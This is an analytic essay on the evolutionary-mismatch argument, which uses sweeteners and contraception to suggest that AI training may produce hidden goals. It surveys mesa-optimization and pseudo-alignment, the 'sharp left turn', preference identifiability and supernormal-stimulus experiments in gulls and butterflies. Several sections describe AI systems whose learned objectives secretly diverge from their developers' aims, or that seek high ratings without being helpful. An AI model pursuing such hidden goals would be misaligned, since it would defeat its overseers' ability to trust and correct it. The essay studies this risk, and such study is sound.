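# Evolutionary mismatch as evidence that new options expose hidden goals

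## The argument from contraception and sweeteners

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped an organism's ancestors reproduce becomes harmful because the environment has changed. Biologists and psychologists often illustrate the idea with the human taste for sweetness. In the environment where that taste evolved, calories were scarce and sweet foods such as ripe fruit supplied them, so people who sought out those foods tended to have more surviving children. Chemists have since made sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no calories, and people still enjoy it.

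This is puzzling on one natural view of evolution. If the taste for sweetness exists because sweet food kept people alive long enough to reproduce, one might expect it to fade when sweetness comes without the food. Contraception is even more puzzling, because couples use it to have sex, the act on which human reproduction has always depended, without having children.

Several writers on artificial intelligence, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cite cases like contraception and sweeteners as a warning. They argue that an AI system that behaves well while it can do only a few things may behave very differently once it can do more. How strongly the biology supports their argument depends on how each new object affected the organism and how closely machine training resembles natural selection.

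### Fitness, mechanism and mismatch

Natural selection occurs when members of a species differ from one another, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some inherited differences affect how many offspring survive. Over many generations, the variants that lead to more surviving offspring become common. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters than squirrels without it, so the urge spread. The squirrels didn't need to know that winter was coming, or that eating in January makes mating in spring possible.

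Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism's genes to later generations, including the copies that relatives carry. (AI writers usually call it "inclusive genetic fitness".) A sister's children count towards it, though less than one's own, because a sister has an even chance of sharing any given gene variant. The word "expected" matters because fitness is the number of offspring that a given design of animal would produce on average, regardless of how many one individual happens to have, as the anthropologist Donald Symons stresses in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990).

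A mechanism is the process of perceiving, wanting or learning that produces a behaviour. Its reproductive advantage explains why it evolved, but it can run without any representation of that advantage. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) give an example in *The Past Explains the Present*. Inbreeding raises the risk of genetic disease, so selection favoured people who avoided sex with close kin. People can't see relatedness directly, and the mechanism appears to rely on a cue, meaning a perceptible feature that used to accompany something that mattered for fitness. The cue here is close association during the first years of life, which dampens sexual interest later on. Among foragers, children who grew up together in this way were often siblings. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small nursery groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in each other, because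 the mechanism responded to the same cue even though they would have been suitable partners.

Symons calls an environment novel if at least one feature to which a species is adapted now lies outside its historical range, even if gravity, temperature and most other things are unchanged. He cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. To get a supply that lasted twelve hours, some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back. Symons sees no reason to expect this behaviour to have a hidden benefit, whereas a researcher who expects behaviour to serve fitness has to look for one. Symons regards novel environments as natural experiments that show what evolved mechanisms respond to, and he suspects that fast food may reveal more about human appetite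 than the diet of hunter-gatherers does.

Both 1990 papers criticised colleagues who explained human customs by showing that the customs increased people's number of descendants. One of those colleagues, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that varied social systems all express a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons answered that no brain could run on such a rule, just as no chess program could consist only of the instruction to win. He wrote that fitness maximising is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer".

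Tooby and Cosmides argued that no decision rule can maximise fitness in every possible environment. A rule has to rely on cues the organism can perceive, and what a cue indicates depends on the environment. Growing up together indicates that two children are siblings in a foraging band but non-siblings in a kibbutz nursery. A rule meant to work in every environment therefore could not rely on any cue, and without cues it could produce only random behaviour. Fitness itself cannot serve as the cue because it lies in the future. Whether an infant's body devotes 12% or 14% of its metabolic activity to immune function at six months may affect reproduction at age 42, but the infant cannot observe that effect.

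Their conclusion still allows for goals. Humans do plan, they write, but for things that went along with fitness in the past, such as sweetness, sexual arousal and relief from pain. That makes people "ancestral-environment fitness-cue maximizers", if they maximise anything. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the better-known wording, from a chapter the pair published in 1992: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation here is an inherited feature that spread because it solved a recurring problem for the organism's ancestors. To execute it is to do what the feature produces, whether or not the problem still exists.

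### The five premises

The argument about AI adds a concern with options. An agent's option set is the range of actions or objects actually available to it at a given time. A novel option is one that was absent from the option sets in which selection or learning shaped the behaviour. In these terms the argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped behaviour by its reproductive results.
2. With the options their ancestors had, organisms behaved as if they were aiming at reproduction.
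3. With novel options, their behaviour departs from that aim.
4. So their motives were never for reproduction, and the lack of options hid this.
5. An AI system's good behaviour under limited options may hide its goals in the same way.

A forager under a fruit tree illustrates Premise 2. The forager might pick the fruit because they like sweetness, want calories, or want as many descendants as possible and know that starving people have few. An onlooker could not tell from this choice which goal the forager has. If sucralose were also available, foragers with different goals might choose differently.

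The 1990 papers use family size as evidence for premise 3. Symons observes that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and that they know this, because everyone has met couples of ordinary means with many children. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose families averaged more than ten children, and remark that other people have shown no notable tendency to copy their reproductive success.

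The step to AI in premise 5 depends on a similarity between natural selection and training. Developers train chatbots partly by strengthening whatever produced the answers that people rated highly. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that such ratings do not clearly distinguish a system that does what is helpful from one that does whatever makes the user call it helpful. Soares drew the human parallel on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that the gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was small in the ancestral environment but "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

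### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky brought the point from evolutionary psychology to online readers interested in AI. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), he compared the taste bud to a Phillips-head screwdriver, which does not change shape when used on a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended. He added that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. The essay is about the difference between what caused a thing and what the thing now does, and it does not mention AI.

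Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why selection did not produce a creature that cares only about fitness. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle if it is born with enough knowledge of what leads to reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides are more sceptical of an all-purpose maximiser. For millions of years, he argues, brains could learn from reward but could not reason about remote consequences, so the rewards that evolved were for things close at hand, like the taste of fat. When human ancestors began to reason about consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had. Building a new motive from scratch would have been a far larger change, and nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Humans therefore ended up with many separate desires and the ability to invent condoms.

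*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a technical vocabulary. It calls the training process the base optimizer, and the criterion by which that process selects among possible systems the base objective. Training may produce a network that itself searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by some internal standard. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer, and its standard the mesa-objective. The programmers write the base objective but never directly specify the mesa-objective, so the two can agree throughout training and differ later. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which. If it heads for the red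 objects, it is "pseudo-aligned".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an illustration from another field. Fitness is the base objective, human brains are the mesa-optimizers, and the decision not to have children is a "possible example" of the brains' objectives diverging from fitness. Later retellings tend to omit the paper's footnote, which says that the real situation is more complicated and that the comparison is only "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

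In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the comparison to support a prediction about AI. He expects that some system will eventually become highly competent far outside the situations it was trained on, an event he calls the "sharp left turn", and that its good conduct will not extend as far as its competence. Contraception is part of his "central analogy". Before apes could reason abstractly, they ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Their human descendants became able to eat and mate for the sake of fitness, but invented condoms instead. Soares argues that competence extends further because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, whereas nothing comparable draws a system's objectives towards those its makers prefer. On this account, the growth in ability that makes new options available also reveals the underlying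 motives.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, presents the argument as a problem of prediction. According to the *IABIED Book Review*, they imagine two aliens trying to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects people to eat only what nourishes them and to have sex only when it leads to offspring. The other expects people to have various drives that correlated with fitness, and to go on valuing those drives for themselves even after they understand evolution. People's use of sucralose and contraception proves the second alien right. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book uses this analogy to answer the idea that developers will end up with a friendly AI if they keep selecting for friendly responses.

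The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's case as the claim that an observer can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from the process that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's restatement, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is closer to the language of options. In his version, training leaves the system with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high reward, and the same drives lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith doubts parts of this, partly because AI systems, unlike early humans, may grasp the relevant concepts early in their formation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the argument that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

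### A modest claim and a strong one

Soares noticed that people who disputed the analogy with him were often disputing different claims, so in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) he separates two. The modest claim is that humans do not literally optimise for fitness and regularly trade some of it for other things they value. The strong claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

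Soares relies on thought experiments for the modest claim. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that better served your survival and reproduction. A fitness maximiser would accept. It would also agree to be killed and replaced by an entity that used its atoms to spread its genes as widely as possible. Soares expects most readers to find that second offer abhorrent. He grants that many people care a great deal about having children but doubts they care about the children's genomes, since parents would go on loving children who somehow moved to silicon bodies.

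The modest claim is about motives, so a large population does not refute it. Tooby and Cosmides addressed this objection in 1990. They noted that humanity had grown from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, largely or entirely through better food production and medicine, and that growth on that scale could hide any number of mechanisms that no longer serve reproduction.

To reach the strong claim, Soares argues that two aims can lead to much the same actions in ordinary conditions but very different ones when an agent has the power to push either aim to its limit. He calls the modest claim "hopefully uncontroversial" and the strong one less obvious, though clear to him. A commenter replied that the ancestral record does not settle whether "fitness" covers only genomes or also other copied patterns of information. Neither claim matches a numbered premise. The modest claim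 is weaker than premise 4, because people could fail to maximise fitness and still have some motive directed at reproduction. Premise 5 is that an AI's goals may be hidden, whereas the strong claim is about how bad the result would be if those goals were as far from its makers' aims as human values are from fitness.

### Three readings of a misfire

When a new option breaks the link between a behaviour and its old reproductive result, there are three possible readings. On the *exposed* reading, the organism already had a goal, meaning an outcome that it represents and adjusts its behaviour to reach, and the new option let it reach that outcome without the reproductive result that used to follow. On the *extended* reading, a response to a cue carried over to a new object that displays the cue, and no represented outcome guided the behaviour. On the *formed* reading, the organism learned a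 new want from dealing with the new object.

Premise 4 assumes the exposed reading, since a motive can only have been hidden if it already existed. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* itself describes a case that looks more like a response tied to a cue than a hidden motive. Beavers start plugging holes when they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

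## What choices from a narrow set of options leave undetermined

An onlooker could not tell from the forager's choice of fruit whether the forager wanted sweetness, calories or descendants. Simple arithmetic shows how completely such choices can fail to identify a goal, and what sort of option would help identify it.

### A forager and four foods

Suppose a forager chooses among a berry, a fig and some honey. The berry has 1 unit of sweetness and 1 of energy, the fig has 2 of each, and the honey has 4 of each. Suppose too that the forager values foods by this formula:

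value = w1 × sweetness + w2 × energy

The weights w1 and w2 are how much the forager cares about sweetness and energy. A berry is worth w1 + w2, a fig twice as much and the honey four times as much. If the forager always takes honey over figs and figs over berries, w1 + w2 must be positive. An observer can learn nothing more about the weights from any number of these choices, because each food's worth depends only on their sum.

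Now someone offers the forager a sweetener with 4 units of sweetness and no energy. Its value is 4 × w1, but the old choices did not determine w1. The table compares four foragers, each with weights that add up to 1.

| Forager | w1 | w2 | Berry | Fig | Honey | Sweetener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only sweetness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Wants only energy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Wants both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
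| Wants sweetness, avoids energy | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

All four make the same choices among the old foods and differ only on the sweetener. The energy seeker ranks it below a berry, while the energy avoider (a dieter, perhaps) ranks it above everything. The sweetness seeker has no reason to prefer it to honey, so offering it beside honey may not distinguish the sweetness seeker from the energy seeker. An observer who wants to tell those two apart should offer it beside a fig instead.

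Bayes' rule gives the effect of the old choices on an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with some odds that the forager wants sweetness rather than energy, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed choice if the forager wants sweetness divided by its probability if the forager wants energy. Suppose foragers make slips and pick honey over a fig only nine times in ten. Honey is worth 4 and a fig 2 on either hypothesis, so the probability of picking honey is 0.9 on both, and the ratio is 1. Even a thousand such choices leave the odds unchanged. An observer who began 70% confident that the forager wants energy is still 70% confident, and any reason for that figure must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how taste works. The observer may be surprised when the forager later takes the sweetener, but the old choices gave no evidence for an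 energy goal.

Familiar options can distinguish between the two goals too. A fatty nut with no sweetness and 5 units of energy would be the energy seeker's favourite food and worthless to the sweetness seeker. Real foragers eat nuts and meat, so their options were less narrow than those in the example. Likewise, people have always been able to have sex during pregnancy, when it cannot lead to conception. Adding more fruits to the example would not help distinguish between the goals if sweetness and energy still always rose and fell together.

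### What more environments can settle

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's reward function (a numerical measure of what it is after) from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate harmless ambiguity from serious ambiguity. Doubling both of the forager's weights would change no choice in any environment, so they regard this as a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. The balance between w1 and w2 is a serious ambiguity because it affects choices in some environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove the serious ambiguity, assuming the agent always does what is best by its own reward function.

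The problem is much worse without that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns what an agent wants into what it does. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A forager who takes honey may like sweetness and be good at getting it, or hate sweetness and be reliably bad at avoiding it. The planner may even ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour whatever the agent wants, much as a cue-bound response does.

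Watching the forager in more environments does not rule these possibilities out. A preference for simple explanations does not either, because the explanation that the forager hates sweetness is roughly as simple as the sensible one. People still dismiss it, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rationality that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They object to one possible assumption of this kind, that human behaviour was optimal in the ancestral environment, because it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

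Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choice without also knowing its beliefs. They imagine a medical AI system that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients, and then has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the system has observed. On one model, treatment A succeeds in 20% of the new patients and treatment B in 80%. On the other, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%. The observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose without knowing which model it uses.

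### Exposed, extended or formed

Suppose the forager takes the sweetener. On the exposed reading, the forager already had a goal, perhaps tasting something sweet, and the sweetener is another way to reach it. On the extended reading, the forager has a ready-made response of eating whatever tastes sweet, as a beaver plugs whatever sounds like running water. On the formed reading, the forager came to want the sweetener by using it, without an old want that it satisfied or a ready-made response to it.

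Comparing foragers who have never tasted the sweetener with experienced ones would help show whether learning created the want for it. If it did, the new foragers should show little interest. If the sweetener satisfied an existing goal or triggered an existing response, they should take to it at once, though they may need a first taste because a white powder does not look sweet. Observing one forager over repeated exposures gives similar evidence. A want created by learning should grow from almost nothing, whereas an existing goal of tasting sweetness should be apparent as soon as the forager knows what the powder does. A forager who wanted energy and mistook the powder for a source of it should lose interest after going hungry a few times.

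Neither comparison separates the exposed reading from the extended one, because an old goal and an old response could both appear at first contact. To tell them apart, an observer has to remove the outcome that might be the goal and see whether the behaviour changes. The sweetener already removes the energy, but a forager who keeps eating it might have the taste as a goal or might only be responding to a cue. The observer therefore has to make the taste unattractive, for instance by feeding the forager sweet things until they lose their appeal, and then see whether the forager still sets out for the powder. The observer could also move the powder so that getting it takes an unfamiliar action. Working out a new route to it would show that the forager has a goal, which continuing to chew whatever tastes sweet would not.

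A single choice of the sweetener doesn't show why the forager chose it. The forager may have had the taste as a goal, responded to the cue, or acquired the want last month. The forager may also have wanted energy and assumed that anything so sweet must be nourishing. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Guala gives an example of how beliefs hide preferences. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he prefers it and Tony because he thinks his favorite, Pizza Vesuvio, is closed. Someone who saw only where they ate would conclude that they prefer the same pizzeria.

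### Can a preference exist before its object does?

Premise 4, that a lack of options *hid* people's real motives, can be true only if those motives already existed. But it is not obvious that anyone can have a preference about an object that nobody has made yet.

On one view, a preference is a disposition, which can exist without ever showing itself, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Guala defends a version of this view in which preferences depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift apply the idea to consumers, taking up the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson's proposal that people have "inherent" preferences that exist "even before being tested". Their example is a child who has never eaten chocolate but is disposed to like sweet foods, and who prefers chocolate to broccoli on first tasting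 the two.

Jumping spiders provide good experimental evidence for such dispositions. Males in a Utah population of *Habronattus sansoni* are brown and black. In *Latent preference for red ornamentation drives interspecific mating in nascent jumping spider*, Yan, Huh and colleagues (2025) painted the mouthparts and front legs of males with either red or brown eyeliner. Each group had about twenty males, and 45% of the red ones mated, compared with 11% of the brown ones. The females evidently had a disposition that they could not show when choosing among their own males. Yan and colleagues call it a latent preference, rather than a permissive one, in which a female accepts a wide range of variations on what she already knows. They could not determine whether the females were responding to redness or to unfamiliarity. The females' ancestors may also have met red males, since red is common in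 the genus and related species have interbred.

Aspartame avoids that last difficulty, since no primate had encountered it before chemists made it. According to *Systematic analysis reveals novel insight into the molecular determinants of function*, Old World monkeys, apes and humans all have a form of the sweet taste receptor that detects aspartame, and New World monkeys do not. This difference evolved millions of years before aspartame existed. However, neither a taste receptor nor a spider's readiness to mate with a red male is a goal. Both cases establish a prior disposition, which the exposed and extended readings equally require, but premise 4 needs a prior motive.

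The opposing answer is that people make up at least some of their preferences when they choose. *The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Slovic, opens with a comparison Tversky and Thaler made in 1990 between this view and that of a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic's main evidence comes from gambles, including a study at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both have an average gain of 9 chips, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

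The likely explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and lower it too little, whereas people who choose between bets focus more on the odds. If choosing and pricing yield opposite rankings, at most one of them can reflect a ranking that the gambler already had. The economists David Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Because the two casino bets are worth the same on average, this is also a case where people are least likely to have a settled preference, so it is weaker evidence about choices between things as different as chocolate and broccoli.

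Choosing between snacks is closer to the forager's problem. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then made 210 choices each between pairs of them. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When the same pair came up twice, people were more likely to repeat their choice if little time had passed. In the best-fitting model, each choice raised the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people work out a snack's value as they deliberate, weighting its features according to their state of mind, so that a very hungry person gives more weight to nourishment. If so,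 the forager's w1 and w2 would also vary from hour to hour.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "constructed". As *Values and preferences* (2011) points out, it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person calculates it at the moment of choice. A calculated preference can still depend on stable weights. The forager who first meets the sweetener has to work out that it is worth 4 × w1, but w1 may have been the same for years. Chimpanzees seem able to make this sort of calculation, since *Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* found that they could anticipate how much they would like untried mixtures of familiar ingredients. It is fair to call such a preference hidden, because the weights existed before there was an occasion to apply them.

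If the weights shift with hunger or with how the question is asked, the forager had at most a range of possible preferences beforehand. And if the new object has an effect the forager has never experienced, as a drug might, the formula has no term for that effect until experience supplies one. The forager may have been disposed to acquire the new want, but the same is true of every want that anyone learns, so calling such a want a hidden goal would no longer distinguish having a goal from being able to learn one.

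## What animals choose when offered artificial stimuli

In the 1930s, biologists were already making dummies of a parent, a rival, a mate or an egg, changing one feature at a time, showing the dummies to animals and counting the responses. More recently, biologists have used the same technique with spiders, painting a male's face red to see whether females will mate with him.

In spring, a male three-spined stickleback turns red underneath and drives other males out of his territory. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes putting models into more than twenty occupied territories. The males attacked crude models with a red underside much more fiercely than lifelike ones with no red. Models with a red back were much less effective at provoking attacks than those with a red underside.

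Dummies can separate features that always occur together in nature, as the sweetener in the forager example separates sweetness from energy. They can also go beyond the natural range. Field observation shows how gull chicks respond to real bills, but an experimenter can offer them a cardboard bill twice as long as any real one. Plotting the number of responses against bill length gives a response function, which shows the strength of the response at each value of a feature.

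### Running a dummy experiment

Laughing gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to get the half-digested food inside it. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* describes an experiment in North Carolina in June 1959, in which Jack Hailman and his wife held flat cardboard heads in front of chicks and counted the pecks. Each chick saw five models for a minute each, in random order because chicks lose interest as a session goes on. A complete head drew an average of 19.2 pecks, a bill without a head 7.1, and a head without a bill 1.1. The bill therefore matters more than the rest of the head, but the averages for the two parts add up to less than half the average for the complete head.

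Changing only one feature of a stimulus is difficult. For example, a red card and a green card usually differ in brightness as well as colour. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, let chicks approach one of two lit panels and varied the brightness of each. Brightness made almost no difference to how often the chicks chose red. But they chose one green of intermediate brightness in only 6% of its trials, compared with 31% for the greens one step brighter and one step dimmer. An experimenter who had used only the intermediate green would have greatly overestimated the chicks' dislike of green.

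### The red spot and its retellings

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half, and newly hatched chicks peck at the spot until the parent brings up food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed two chicks a stuffed gull's head with the spot and another with the spot painted over. According to Tinbergen, the chicks pecked 66 times at the first and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen later varied the spot's colour and position, and textbooks often cite his experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red.

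His original data did not show this. When Tinbergen moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left behind his data sheets and models, which came into the hands of Carel ten Cate, another Leiden biologist. Machteld (2013), who did a PhD under ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's descriptions of when and how he had done the experiment, and what he had found, moved away from the original study over the years.

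In Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He blamed his design, because he had shown the red-spotted model more often than any other, and adjusted the figures to compensate. His books of 1951 and 1953 no longer mentioned the adjustment, according to a news report by John Whitfield that appears in Talpa's *The red spot*. They presented the experiment as if he had shown every model equally often.

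The original design could hide a preference for red. Suppose a chick pecks 10 times when it first sees the red spot and two fewer times at each later showing, so that it averages 6 pecks over five showings. If the chick sees a black spot only once and pecks it 8 times, black would appear to be the favourite.

In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of the old models, using both Tinbergen's original schedule and one that showed every model equally often. On the original schedule, red was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. On the equal schedule, red came first and the other models kept the same ranking. Tinbergen had been right about the chicks' preference and the flaw in his design, but the experiment described in his books was not carried out until about sixty years later.

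### A red rod with white bands

Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip. The rod did not look like a head, yet it was more effective than any of the many altered heads they had tried. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus, meaning an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

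Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Viola Ross-Smith did, in her doctoral research at Cardiff University on lesser black-backed gulls on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. These gulls are closely related to herring gulls and have the same red spot. She hatched chicks in an incubator so that they had never seen a parent (Ross-Smith 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*). In one experiment, she gave a model head one feature of the rod at a time and showed the resulting models to 22 chicks.

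| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with white bands | 20.9 |

Separately, the four features added 0.1, 0.6, 3.5 and 6.7 pecks. The stripes added the most, although no gull has white stripes on its bill. The gains sum to 10.9, close to the rod's actual advantage of 10.5 over the ordinary head. Tinbergen had described similar sums in other animals, where each missing feature reduced the same response.

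A second experiment gave less clear results. Ross-Smith tested 22 other chicks with heads that each lacked a different one of the rod's four features. Leaving out the stripes again had the largest effect. But the ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks, almost as many as the rod's 22.0 and significantly more than the 14.1 for a long, thin, red bill without stripes. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks peck at close to their maximum rate once a model has enough of the rod's features. This can't explain why the ordinary head, which had none of the added features, drew about twice as many pecks as in the first experiment. Something about those chicks, or the two days on which she tested them, must have made a difference.

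In a third experiment, with 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks and the ordinary head 17.1. Across the three experiments, the rod drew 101%, 9% and 27% more pecks than the head, and the 9% difference was not statistically significant. The preference is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the textbook account suggests.

### Why chicks peck at the rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill seen from below. A hatchling crouching under its parent would see a narrow bill with the red spot stretched into a line. Ross-Smith tested this in her third experiment by including a model of the underside of a gull's head. It drew 16.2 pecks, slightly fewer than the ordinary side view, but it should have drawn more if Tinbergen and Perdeck were right. They also thought the resemblance mattered only at a chick's first feed, but the rod's advantage grew as chicks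 got older. A view from below also doesn't explain the white bands.

Ross-Smith prefers the idea that chicks mistake the rod for food. In their first days, gull chicks eat many soft, thin animals, and on Flat Holm these include reddish ragworms with segmented bodies. In her feeding tests, chicks tended to choose food that was striped, red or thin like the rod. She also cites a 1981 study by Conover and Miller, in which chicks peeped at model heads but stayed relatively quiet with rods, even while pecking them vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the heads for parents and the rods for food.

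*The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that Arctic tern chicks seem specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects attached to a bill. It also reports that herring gull chicks can tell a fish's head from its tail before they need to. So chicks plausibly hatch with some ability to recognise prey.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran instead attributes the preference to an accident of how the chick's nervous system processes what it sees. Ross-Smith could not rule this out. The same accident may also cause a liking for striped food, in which case her feeding tests would give the same results.

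### Giant eggs and fast wings

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, used the method on adult gulls. A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will try to roll it back in. In the 1950s and 1960s, Baerends and his students took about two hundred fake eggs to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Some had unusual patterns, and others were square or gigantic. The researchers replaced real eggs with the fakes or placed the fakes beside nests, then watched what the birds did.

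The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that size and shape mattered most to the gulls. They ignored flat eggs and had little interest in square ones, but tried very hard to retrieve a big square egg with rounded corners. It also reports that the gulls were indifferent to colour. This is probably too sweeping, since Ross-Smith cites later work by Baerends and Rudolf Drent among studies that found supernormal responses to particular sizes and colours of egg.

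Tinbergen and his colleagues flew paper models past male graylings, butterflies that chase passing females before courting them. The males responded most to a dark model that fluttered like a butterfly and passed close by, much as a real female does. Making a pale, gliding model flutter increased their response as much as painting it dark. By contrast, Dietrich Magnus reported in 1958 that male silver-washed fritillaries, large orange butterflies whose wings produce a flickering pattern in flight, preferred flicker rates far above those of any real female.

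### What a count of responses leaves out

The fritillary's response function shows that males would pursue something that flickers faster than a female, but not whether they have mating as a goal and take rapid flicker as a sign of an excellent mate, or are only responding to a cue. The gull chicks' pecks are similarly ambiguous. Conover and Miller had to listen to the chicks' calls to find evidence that the chicks treated a head and a rod as different kinds of thing.

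If a chick loses interest in a model that never feeds it, that is not enough to show that the chick has a goal either. The chick might be adjusting to the absence of food, but animals also stop responding to harmless things just from meeting them repeatedly. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less as a session went on even when every model was new to them, and she suspects they were getting used to the test surroundings.

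Response functions are also specific to an activity, so they do not rank stimuli by how much an animal likes them in general. Male graylings chase paper butterflies of any colour with equal vigour, and Tinbergen long believed that the species was colour-blind. But when he watched graylings looking for flowers, they strongly preferred yellow and blue.

### How often the artificial version wins

Artificial stimuli are stronger than natural ones less often than the famous cases suggest. Hailman compared twelve altered models with his standard model of a laughing gull head, and ten drew fewer pecks on average. One of the two exceptions was a more detailed and realistic head. The other had a sharper bill and drew 26.9 pecks to the standard's 26.8. A long, thin bill drew 20.7, though its difference from the standard was not statistically significant. A head with white imitation food in its bill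 drew 1.9, and many chicks turned away from it and tried to hide.

An animal's preference for an exaggerated feature can depend on the stimulus's other features. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, hatched domestic chicks in darkness and gave them a choice between one large square and five small ones with the same total area. When the squares were red, 35 chicks went first to the large one and 11 to the small ones. When the squares were yellow, 22 of the 62 chicks never left the middle of the arena, and most of the others went first to the small squares. Testing only red squares would have suggested that chicks simply prefer larger objects.

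Preferences can also reverse as a feature becomes more extreme. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, about 18.6 times in 30 seconds. They pecked 15.7 times at a 12-millimetre rod and 13.3 times at a 1-millimetre one.

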